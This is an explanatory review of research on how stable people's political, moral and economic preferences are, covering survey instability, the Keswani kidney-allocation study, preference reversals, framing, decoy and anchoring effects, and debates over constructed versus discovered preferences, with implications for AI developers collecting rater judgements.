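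Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed the inconsistency in people's answers to vague survey questions. Someone who firmly supports public housing for the poor, but not for anyone else, has no obvious answer to a vague question about housing, so she might agree one year and disagree the next. When Achen estimated how much error the vagueness caused and corrected for it, nearly all the inconsistency disappeared. He also noted that Converse had to reword his questions for members of Congress, who found the originals too simple to answer, so the comparison between politicians and the public is less informative.

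These accounts are hard to choose between because both predict answers that are noisy but don't drift. Achen's correction removes random variation whatever its source, including any wavering by the respondent. The same goes for a simpler method that Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder used in *The Strength of Issues* (2008). They averaged many survey questions on the same broad subject, found that people's positions became much more stable, and concluded that most voters hold stable views, at least on broad subjects. The increase in stability is what one would expect if each answer combines a fixed position with independent error. In the example with a reliability of 0.5, averaging four readings cuts the error variance from 100 to 25 and raises the correlation to 100/125, or 0.8.

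Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) tested this in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*. If vague questions cause the instability, averaging should steady everyone's answers, but if many people have no settled opinion, the answers of those who know little about the issue should remain unstable. They measured knowledge by asking people which candidate or party stood further to the left on each issue.

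In an American survey, people's answers to a single economic question in 1972 and 1976 had an average correlation of 0.43, and combining four questions raised it to 0.61. The correlation for the combined score was 0.88 among people who had placed the candidates correctly on all four issues in both years, but 0.36 among those who had placed them correctly on none. Across six such surveys in the United States and Britain, the averages for these two groups were 0.82 and 0.34. The same person also tended to be steadier on issues where they knew the parties' positions than on issues where they didn't, so the result doesn't just reflect some people paying more attention to surveys.

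Freeder and colleagues estimate that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. This supports Converse more than his critics, though measuring views with single questions makes them look less stable than they are. People held stable views mainly when they knew their party's position and agreed with it. Some of them may have been repeating the party line, while others may have learned the party's position because they already cared about the issue.

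People who give unstable answers may still have views on the issue. Zaller and Feldman argued that people often hold conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Such a person has a constructed preference rather than a non-attitude. A developer who averages a rater's answers to many questions about political bias would get a steadier score in either case, but wouldn't learn whether the answers reflected constructed preferences or non-attitudes.

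### Who should get the kidney?

Moral choices might be steadier than answers about housing policy, since more seems to depend on them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the years of life they would gain, their number of dependent children, their time on the waiting list and how much they drank before diagnosis. Participants made 60 choices per session, in up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

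Six cases appeared twice in every session. In two of them, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In another two, two features favoured each patient and the rest were equal. In the last two, four features favoured each patient. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients between left and right so that participants would be less likely to remember their earlier answers.

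On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case, and least often when seven features pointed the same way. A simple retest would make people look less consistent than these figures do. If someone departs from her usual answer 20% of the time, independently on each occasion, two of her answers will disagree 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time.

Answers were less stable when a person found the case difficult, took longer or weighed more features. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is not just noise, because it relates to how people were thinking. However, this pattern is compatible with fixed preferences. They measured difficulty by how close the two patients' scores were for that participant under the Bradley–Terry model. The same model predicts that even someone whose scores never change will sometimes change their answer when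 the two scores are nearly equal.

To see whether the preferences themselves changed, the researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature in each session. They then checked how often the weights from different sessions predicted the same choices. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, which error alone would not cause, but the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.12). They also split participants into four groups, dividing them at the median on both kinds of stability.

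| Answers to repeated cases | Estimated weights | People | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Began with fairly simple rules and relied increasingly on their most important features |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more complex rules and also simplified them |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many features but changed their relative importance |

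Splitting people at the median always labels about half of them unstable, so the group sizes don't show how common real change is. Eight weights are also hard to estimate from 60 inconsistent choices, so some of the 153 people in the last group may have kept the same priorities while their noisy answers made the estimates vary. The measure of change in their weights added up the differences between successive sessions, so it could only rise over time.

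The instability made people harder to predict. The researchers trained a separate Bradley–Terry model for each participant, with a small neural network producing the scores. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for participants who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. For GPT-2, an early language model that they trained on everyone's choices together, the difference was 5 points. No model could remove all of this error, since even one that always predicted a person's usual answer would be wrong 20% of the time if she departed from it that often. But in the group that was unstable on both measures, models trained on a single session also became less accurate as time passed, clearly so for three of the four sessions tested. This is better evidence than the higher error rates that some people's priorities were changing.

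### Which changes should an AI follow?

Someone might weigh all eight features in her first session but by her fifth look only at years of life gained. Her choices would be the same whether she was tired and taking a shortcut or had learned through practice what she really cares about. If she was tired, Keswani and colleagues think an AI should probably learn from her earlier, more careful choices. But her later choices are the better guide if practice has clarified what she values.

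People who keep weighing many features raise a similar problem. If they haven't settled on a view, it makes sense to show them more cases and wait. If they think every patient deserves individual consideration, a developer could use their current preferences and point out the cases where they contradicted themselves. The technical remedies also differ. Giving more weight to recent choices suits someone who has learned something, while methods designed for noisy data suit someone who was distracted. The researchers conclude that developers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. Repeating the task when the person is rested would also help show whether she still prefers the simpler rule.

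Even if people's reasons showed a sincere change of mind, they would not settle which preference should count. The study's participants were members of the public judging imaginary patients, so doctors making real allocations may be more consistent. Two weeks is also a short time for values to change, although other researchers have followed up after two years with people who had rated AI models.

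### Can people predict their own changes?

A developer might ask raters whether they expect to feel the same way in future. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson suggested in *The End of History Illusion* (2013) that people underestimate how much they will change. In studies with more than 19,000 adults, they asked some people how much their personality, values or tastes had changed in the past ten years and others how much they expected to change in the next ten. People of a given age predicted less change than people ten years older reported. In another study, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago play now.

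The comparison is weak if the older group exaggerated how much they had changed, as they may have. To check this for personality, the researchers used a survey that had tested the same Americans about ten years apart. The measured change was close to what people in their own study remembered and larger than what others predicted. But two tests taken years apart contain separate measurement errors, which look like change even in someone who has stayed the same. Predicted change doesn't include the second test's error, because people describe themselves and predict their future answers in one sitting.

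People may also have good reason to predict little change. Suppose someone expects to move 10 points on a scale in the next decade but has no idea in which direction. Her best single guess is her present score, even though she is sure it will be wrong. To show that she underestimates change, researchers would have to ask how far she might move, as well as where she expects to end up, and then test her again ten years later.

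## Why does the same person choose differently when the question changes?

A person's answers can also change within an hour, too soon for her tastes to have changed. She may choose one option but put a higher price on another, or choose differently when outcomes are described as deaths instead of lives saved. Such changes violate the assumption of invariance, which holds that preferences don't depend on how a question is asked. Psychologists have documented many of these changes since the late 1960s. Some have persisted despite determined efforts to eliminate them, while others appear mainly when an experimenter describes the options in numbers.

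### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Suppose someone can play one of two bets on a roulette wheel with 36 equally likely numbers.

| Bet | Win | Lose | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | $4 with chance 35/36 | $1 with chance 1/36 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | $16 with chance 11/36 | $1.50 with chance 25/36 | $3.85 |

The expected value is the average result over many spins. For the safe bet it is (35 × 4 − 1 × 1)/36, and for the long shot it is (11 × 16 − 25 × 1.50)/36. The averages are so close that a person could reasonably prefer either bet. She should want more money to give up the bet she prefers than to give up the other.

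Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found that people often choose one bet but ask a higher price for the other. In their first experiment, 173 students chose between a safe bet and a long shot in each of six pairs, then named the lowest price they would accept for each bet. No money changed hands. The students chose the safe bet about half the time. When they did, they priced the long shot higher in 83% of cases. When they chose the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher in only 6% of cases.

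The third experiment used the two bets in the table, with points in place of dollars (400 points for the $4 prize), along with five similar pairs. Fourteen students received long individual instructions, answered every question three times and played for real money. To encourage honest prices, the experimenter spun a wheel to pick an offer for each bet. If the offer was at least the student's price, the student sold the bet for the offered amount. Otherwise he played it. Under this rule a student does best by naming exactly what the bet is worth to him, since a higher price could only make him miss offers he would have preferred to the bet. The two mismatch rates were still 56% and 11%.

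Lichtenstein and Slovic kept a transcript of their interview with one of these students. He had chosen the safe bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but he had priced the long shot at 500, 650 and finally 550. Someone with those preferences can lose points indefinitely. The experimenter sells him the long shot for 550, lets him swap it for the safe bet he prefers, then buys the safe bet back for 400. He has lost 150 points and owns neither bet, so the same trades can be repeated. Economists call this a money pump. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students about their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after hearing about the money pump. The other two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt.

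Careless answers don't explain the pattern. If people slip less than half the time, random slips can shrink a majority but can't reverse it. In all three experiments, a majority of choices favoured the safe bets (only just, in the first) and a majority of prices favoured the long shots. Indifference is also an unlikely explanation, because 65% of the students in the first experiment never described a preference as "slight".

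The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the psychologists' methods were to blame. Their paper, *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), reports experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They paid some participants according to their decisions and others a flat fee, and they let everyone say they were indifferent. When participants chose the safe bet, those on a flat fee still put a higher price on the long shot 56% of the time, and those playing for real stakes did so 70% of the time. The opposite mismatch stayed below 15% in both groups. Collins and James (2015) conclude that the effect survived all of Grether and Plott's changes. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* also reports the effect among casino patrons in Las Vegas, even for bets that lose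 money on average.

### Lives saved and lives lost

The wording of a question can matter as much as the type of answer requested. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% took the certain option. A second group chose between 400 certain deaths and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die. The two programmes were the same as before, but only 22% took the certain one. Each student saw only one version, but if the groups were alike, at least 50% of people (72 minus 22) would have answered differently under the other wording.

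Tversky and Kahneman explained this with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each extra unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. As a rough illustration, the value of a gain or loss could be represented by the square root of its size.

1. Counting lives saved, the certain option is worth √200, or 14.1. The gamble is worth a third of √600, or 8.2, so the certain option wins.
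2. Counting deaths, the certain option is worth −√400, or −20. The gamble is worth two thirds of −√600, or −16.3, so the gamble wins.

The theory also replaces probabilities with weights that exaggerate small chances and understate moderate and large ones, but the reversal here doesn't need them.

In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the disease problem with more than 6,000 people. This was the first of the Many Labs projects, in which dozens of laboratories run the same experiments. The effect was roughly half its original size (d = 0.60, against 1.13), which corresponds to a gap of somewhat under 30 percentage points between the two wordings. In the same year, David Mandel suggested that people might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the certain option better than the researchers intended. When he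 wrote "exactly 200", the effect of the wording largely disappeared.

That objection does not apply to another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems. One group chose between a 25% chance of winning $30 and a 20% chance of winning $45, and 42% took the $30 option. Another group faced a two-stage game with a 75% chance of ending at the first stage with nothing. Players who reached the second stage received either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, depending on a choice they had made before the game began. The overall odds were the same as in the first problem, since 80% of 25% is 20%, but 74% took the $30 option. People seem to have judged the second stage as if they had already reached it. One participant in ten played for real money.

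People can also miss how their decisions combine. In the same paper, 150 students made two decisions together. Most took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of $1,000, and most took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Together these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. Only 3% of the students picked that pair. When the researchers showed the combined outcomes to a different group of 86 people, all of them picked it.

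### One at a time or side by side

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) kept the wording and the type of answer the same and changed only whether people could compare the options. His 116 participants imagined shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and looked new, while Dictionary B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered about $19 for A and $27 for B, but those who saw only one offered an average of about $24 for A and $20 for B.

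Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. Seeing the dictionaries together lets people judge the number of entries. He tested this with two imaginary applicants for a programming job. One had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in the relevant language. The other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. Students said they had a much clearer idea of what the grades meant (3.7 on a four-point scale) than of the number of programs (2.1). As he predicted, they offered the first applicant the higher salary when they saw the two separately, and the second when they saw both together. In each study, one of the two differences was weak on its own (p = 0.1), but the reversal as a whole was clear.

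This can even make people value a smaller set of goods above a larger one. In Hsee (1998), people who saw only one dinner set judged a set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. The effect has replicated well. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) tested another of Hsee's examples on more than 7,000 people, in which a $45 scarf (expensive for a scarf) seems a more generous present than a $55 coat (cheap for a coat), and found a slightly larger effect than the original study.

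Judging options side by side uses more information than judging each one separately, but Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, questions whether either method is reliable. Comparison can exaggerate a difference that the owner will never notice. Someone who buys the slightly sharper of two televisions will watch it at home without the other one beside it. But without any comparison, she might overlook something that will matter every day, such as the number of words in her dictionary.

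### An option nobody wants

A third option can change the choice between two others even if almost nobody picks it. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, offered 153 business students choices such as this one between beers:

| Beer | Price of a six-pack | Quality out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor | $1.80 | 50 |
| Target | $2.60 | 70 |
| Decoy | $3.00 | 70 |

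The decoy costs more than the target for the same quality, so it is plainly worse than the target but not plainly worse than the competitor, which is cheaper and lower in quality. Adding a decoy raised the target's share by about 9 percentage points on average across six kinds of product, with increases ranging from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for television sets. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the target's share was only 3 points lower, though some may have been repeating their earlier answers.

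This is called the attraction effect. It violates regularity, the very weak condition that adding an option can't make people more likely to choose one already there. Most standard models of choice require regularity, including the version of the Bradley–Terry model for more than two options that R. Duncan Luce set out in 1959.

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, doubted that the attraction effect would occur outside such tables of numbers. They ran 19 tests with things people could see, taste or recognise, including jelly beans, hotel rooms and films, and found it in none of them. The only statistically significant result was in the opposite direction, with Volvic water's share falling from 70% to 52% when "Duck Fart Spring Water" was added to the choice. They also failed to reproduce five published effects with realistic options.

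Their clearest evidence came from gambles. When they gave the chance of winning as a percentage, a decoy raised the target's share from 14% to 28% in one study and from 21% to 37% in another. When they showed the same chance as a shaded wheel, the share barely changed (24% to 26%, and 34% to 35%). Yang and Lynn, in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014), made 91 attempts to produce the effect and succeeded reliably in 11. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions weakened it.

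Huber and his co-authors replied that the effect needs certain conditions, such as that people notice the decoy is worse than the target and don't already have a strong preference between the other two options. Trendl, Stewart and Mullett (2021) met these conditions using films and found, in the words of Rath and colleagues, "a precisely zero effect". Rath and colleagues still defend the effect in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*. They argue that the decoy must be clearly worse than one option but not the other, and that many failed studies of visual judgement didn't meet this requirement. They obtained strong effects with star shapes that did. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2022) proposes that pictures can produce the effect if they show differences of amount, such as size, rather than of kind, such as flavour. But the shaded area of a wheel is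 also an amount, so this doesn't explain why Frederick and colleagues found no effect with wheels.

Evidence from real shopping is limited. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* examined a large set of UK wine purchases. Buyers favoured wines that were both better and cheaper than others on offer, and favoured them more strongly as the number of these inferior alternatives grew. But nobody assigned the wines at random, so the favoured ones may have had other advantages that the data did not record.

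### Irrelevant numbers

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student wrote down whether they would buy each item for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy one item. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. The number acted as an anchor, a starting value that pulls later estimates towards it.

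The order of people's preferences was much steadier than the amounts they would pay. More than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people have only a rough range for what something is worth. A person's first answer within that range may be arbitrary, but they remember it and keep later answers consistent with it. Someone who has just agreed to pay $25 for an ordinary wine will offer at least that much for a better one. Her answers are transitive, even though an irrelevant number determined their level.

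In a second experiment, 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology heard an unpleasant noise, so they knew what they would be pricing. Some first considered hearing it again for 10 cents and others for 50 cents. They then named the payment they would need for noises of different lengths. The 10-cent group asked for an average of 40 cents and the 50-cent group for 60. The difference persisted as they heard the noise more often.

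Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment for *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014) and found a much smaller difference, which was not statistically significant. They also explained why a surprising first result deserves caution. If an effect has a prior probability π of being real, a significant result raises that probability to

power × π / (power × π + 0.05 × (1 − π))

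Power is the chance that the study would detect a real effect, and 0.05 is the chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. If π, the prior probability that the effect is real, is 10% and power is 80%, a significant result raises that probability to 64%. A successful replication with the same power would raise it to about 97%, and a failed one would lower it to about 27%.

Other studies have found that anchors have a moderate average effect on prices. They have a much stronger effect on guesses about facts. In the first Many Labs project, anchors strongly affected people's estimates of things like the height of Mount Everest. The gap between $56 and $16 in the keyboard result is therefore probably an unusually large example of a real effect.

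### Four explanations

These findings all suggest that people put together at least part of an answer when someone asks for it. Psychologists disagree about how. One explanation of the two bets is that the type of answer changes how much weight people give to each feature. As a fraction of $16, the safe bet's prize is 0.25 and the long shot's is 1. Their chances of winning are 0.97 and 0.31. To keep the example simple, we can ignore the small losses and assume that a person gives the prize a weight of w and the chance of winning a weight of 1 − w.

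1. When she chooses, she cares more about the chance, so w is 0.4. The safe bet scores 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.97 = 0.68, and the long shot scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.31 = 0.59. She takes the safe bet.
2. When she names a price, her answer is in dollars, which draws her attention to the dollars in the bet. Now w is 0.6. The safe bet scores 0.54 and the long shot 0.72, so she prices the long shot higher.

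Any change that moves w past about 0.47 reverses the order. The weights are invented, but Lichtenstein and Slovic found evidence of this kind of shift in their second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets. The bigger the long shot's prize was relative to the safe bet's, the more people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but this ratio had no relation to which bet they chose (−0.03). The size of the possible losses affected choices but not prices.

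They proposed that people who name a price start from the prize and adjust downwards too little. For the long shot, the full adjustment from the $16 prize to the expected value of $3.85 is $12.15, so someone who makes only 90% of it names a price of $5.06. For the safe bet, the full adjustment is only 14 cents, so making 90% of it gives a price of about $3.87. The student's final prices in the transcript were close to these, at 550 points for the long shot and 400 for the safe bet.

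According to query theory, which Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed in 2007, people ask themselves a series of questions when they choose, and the answers to the first make it harder to think of answers to the next. Someone selling the long shot might first ask what she would be giving up and think of $16, which makes it harder to think of reasons to let it go. If she is choosing between the bets, she might first ask which is more likely to pay. Poon (2021), in *A Multi-Component Process-Tracing Study of the Attraction Effect*, found that people produced more reasons for the option they chose, and produced them earlier. But they may have chosen first and then listed reasons to match. Johnson, Häubl and Keinan had stronger evidence, because they controlled the order in which people listed their reasons. Owners of a mug usually want more for it than other people would give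 up to get one, and this gap shrank when owners had to start by listing reasons for parting with the mug.

In a third account, decision by sampling, people have no internal scale of value. Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed in 2006 that people instead compare an amount with a few others, either in front of them or from memory, and count how often it is better. If the sums that come to mind are $2, $3, $5, $8 and $20, a prize of $16 beats four of the five and a prize of $4 beats two. When people choose between the two bets, they can compare them directly. The safe bet has the better chance and the smaller loss, so it wins two comparisons out of three. To explain why people put a higher price on the long shot, the theory needs the further assumption that people compare money more often than chances when they name a price.

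The sampling account fits Hsee's dictionaries well, since few people can remember how many entries other dictionaries have. *Learning What to Want* describes a related model in which people infer what they like from earlier comparisons. In this model, the target easily beats the decoy, and that win counts in its favour. In 2015, Stewart and colleagues reported that changing the mix of sums in an experiment changed how steeply the value people placed on money seemed to rise with the amount, as decision by sampling predicts. A later collaboration with economists reproduced the pattern but interpreted it differently.

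The fourth account describes a decision as a race in which evidence builds up until one option is far enough ahead to be chosen. In a common version by Ian Krajbich and colleagues, an option counts at full value while the person looks at it and at a reduced value while she looks at the other. Suppose two snacks are each worth 5 to her, and the one she isn't looking at counts at 30% of its value. While she looks at the first, its lead over the second grows by 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 3.5 per second, and while she looks at the second, that lead shrinks by 3.5 per second. If she spends 60% of the time looking at the first, its lead grows by an average of 0.7 per second, so she will probably choose it even though she likes both equally.

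Looking at the chances favors the safe bet, and looking at the prizes favors the long shot. Eye-tracking shows that people look more at chances when they choose and more at amounts when they name a price. Pleskac (2023) warns that such results don't establish that attention creates value, because moving the eyes is an action and need not match what someone is attending to. If people chose by reaching, their hands would also move towards the chosen item just before the choice, but nobody would conclude that the movement had created the preference. Experiments that control how long people see each item avoid part of this problem. Carrie Armel and colleagues found in 2008 that showing an appealing item for longer made people 6% to 11% more likely to choose it, which is a small effect.

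### What separates the explanations

In 1990, Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found a way to tell whether a reversal comes from mispricing or from circular preferences. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $5.50. She is then offered a choice between each bet and a sure $4.50. If she takes the $4.50 over the long shot, she had overpriced the long shot. If she keeps the safe bet, she had underpriced the safe bet. If she does neither, her preferences are circular, because she prefers the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to $4.50, and $4.50 to the safe bet. Only about 10% of reversals were circular. About two thirds came from overpricing the long shot alone, and overpricing it played a part in most of the rest. This supports explanations in which people give the prize more weight when they name a price.

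In the usual experiment, people choose between gambles side by side but price them one at a time, so Hsee's effect could explain the reversal. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* separated the type of answer from the chance to compare. People favoured the riskier gambles when they judged them separately and the safer ones when they judged them together, whether they were choosing or pricing. This suggests that being able to compare the gambles matters more than the type of answer.

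Older results suggest that judging bets separately is not the whole explanation. Lichtenstein and Slovic recount finding in 1968 that ratings of a bet's attractiveness depend mainly on the chances, as choices do, while prices depend mainly on the amounts. People rate bets one at a time, just as they price them, so ratings should resemble prices if separate judgement explained everything. Both the dollar scale and the lack of a comparison probably contribute to the gap between choices and prices, and how much each contributes may depend on the bets.

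The other accounts are harder to rank because they partly describe the same process at different levels. A shift in attention could make a feature gain weight, and the order of a person's thoughts could direct her attention. The best tests change one step and observe the result, as Johnson's did with the order of reasons. No account has yet explained all five effects with one set of assumptions.

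### How well the effects last

Preference reversals between choices and prices have the strongest evidence, because economists who wanted to remove them repeatedly failed. The difference between joint and separate evaluation also replicates well when one feature is hard to judge alone. The framing effect in the disease problem is real but smaller than it first seemed, and it comes partly from how people interpret the wording. Anchors do shift prices, but the size of the shift varies greatly between studies. The attraction effect is the most fragile of the five, appearing fairly often when options are presented as tables of numbers but seldom when people can see or taste them.

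Experience can reduce some of these effects if it shows people the consequences of their answers. In *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Cox and Grether, 1996), participants sold bets in auctions and saw the market price after each round. Reversals were present in the first round, but after five rounds the prices people asked mostly agreed with their choices. In the wine data, frequent buyers were also much less biased than occasional buyers. They may have known more about wine, or have decided what they wanted before they saw the shelf. Familiarity alone seems to help less. The people who priced the noise heard it repeatedly, but they got no feedback on whether their price was too high or too low.

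People whose choices become more consistent have not always discovered what they want. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found in 2003 that people in repeated auctions tended to move their bids towards the last market price, even when that price carried no information about what the item was worth to them. Someone who does this can become more consistent because she is now anchoring her bids on the market price.

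## Do people have stable values, and can they be elicited?

Trading in a market can teach people to answer consistently, but that doesn't show whether they already had a preference. Some economists think people gradually discover preferences they already hold, while many psychologists think people form at least some of their preferences when asked about them. If raters have preferences and only lack practice, a developer can train them and wait for their answers to settle. If they form their preferences when asked, their answers will partly reflect how the developer asked.

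### Discovered, built or worked out

In 1996 the economist Charles Plott, who had tried with David Grether to make preference reversals disappear, argued that people discover their preferences through experience. In his view, people act on impulse when a task is new, and practice, feedback and real incentives then lead them to choices that reflect what they want. The best evidence for this comes from markets. Slovic notes in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that two teams of economists eventually got rid of reversals by combining repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

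Daniel Kahneman objected that rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do. Someone who loses money whenever she is inconsistent may learn a rule for avoiding the loss without finding out how much she likes either bet.

Slovic thinks people often construct their preferences when asked for them. He compares three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks the third umpire's view fits preferences about important, complex or unfamiliar options, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments.

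One of Slovic's examples is a choice between two road safety programmes that he devised with Amos Tversky and Shmuel Sattath in 1988. Programme X would hold traffic deaths to 500 a year at a cost of $55 million, and programme Y would hold them to 570 for $12 million. When people chose directly, 67% took X. Other people saw the same figures with one missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of them gave a number implying that they would choose X.

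X saves 70 more lives for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 per life. Most people who chose directly acted as if a life was worth at least that much, while nearly everyone who filled in a number implied that it was worth less. Slovic's explanation is that people look for a good reason when they choose, and "it saves more lives" is an excellent one, whereas filling in a number makes them trade lives against money. Neither method is obviously more accurate.

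In 1991 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a position between these two. People have settled answers to questions they know well and have had time to think about, but they must work out other answers from a few basic values. They can do this badly, for instance by forgetting a value they would have wanted to count.

*Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) describes a 1979 experiment that fits this account. People judged how serious a loss to society one death was from each of 34 causes, expressing each answer as a multiple of a standard loss. The standard was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. For a death caused by alcohol, the average multiple was 0.91 in the first group and 0.89 in the second, and across all the causes the two groups' averages correlated at 0.94. The groups agreed closely about which deaths were worse and by how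 much, but their answers put the loss from an alcohol death at $910,000 in one group and $8,900 in the other. People seem to have had views about the relative seriousness of each loss but not about its dollar value. Because these are group averages, they don't establish that each person would give the same answers again.

### Is there a true preference beneath the mistakes?

Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what each person would choose without those mistakes. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. It makes sense in some cases. For example, energy suppliers in some markets sell an identical product at different prices, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest tariff for the amount they use. We can safely assume that they would rather pay less.

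In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) doubt that purification works without an objective standard like price. In an experiment they discuss, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, but students already given the mug wanted $7.12 to give it up. Owning the mug doesn't seem a good reason to value it at more than twice as much, but it's unclear whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

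Their main argument concerns an imaginary cafeteria customer called Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. If purification works, SuperReasoner's choice should reveal Joe's true preference. SuperReasoner knows how much pleasure the cake will give and how much good the fruit will do. But he may find that neither outweighs the other, because no known principle of reasoning fixes how much health a given amount of pleasure is worth. He could then take whichever is at the front, as Joe does, without making an error in reasoning. In that case, removing Joe's errors would leave no true preference to uncover.

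Defenders of purification reply that they can call something a mistake without assuming that each person has a perfect reasoner inside them. In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise. Hausman also accepts that sound reasoning may leave some options unranked. Purification therefore can't supply a standard when people disagree about one, and is most useful when they already agree.

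Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest aim, which they call regularisation. A doctor who decides on a patient's behalf may need consistent preferences to calculate with, and can adjust the patient's answers to make them consistent, as long as nobody claims the patient held the adjusted preferences all along. A developer could treat the scores from a Bradley–Terry model the same way, as a workable summary of inconsistent choices.

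### What people do when they see their own inconsistencies

If people have true preferences that mistakes obscure, they should be able to correct the mistakes once someone points them out. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage described doing this himself when he considered four gambles on a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
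| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Like many people, Savage at first preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2 and gamble 4 to gamble 3. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in gambles 1 and 2, and the same in gambles 3 and 4, so by his own theory they shouldn't affect either choice. The other 11 tickets offer the same choice in both pairs, between $500,000 for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. When Savage considered that choice by itself, he preferred the certain money, so he switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3 and felt that he had corrected an error.

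Infante and colleagues see no reason to think that this line of thought leads to the one correct answer. Savage could have made his choices consistent by keeping gamble 4 and giving up gamble 1. He also admitted that his original choices still attracted him.

In 1974, Slovic and Tversky tested whether other people would follow Savage. Students chose between gambles like these, read one argument for Savage's rule and one against it, and chose again. Most of those who had broken the rule kept their original choices.

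In other studies, people were more willing to revise their choices. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) first asked people which rules they wanted their choices between lotteries to follow, then let them choose, then showed them any conflicts between their choices and the rules. Most people wanted to follow the standard rules, and when they resolved a conflict, they tended to change their choices and keep the rule. Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball asked 596 Cornell students about imaginary retirement investments and pointed out inconsistent choices. On average, the students' reconsidered choices came closer to the standard theory. Lichtenstein and Slovic had earlier interviewed people about reversals and persuaded most of them to change an answer.

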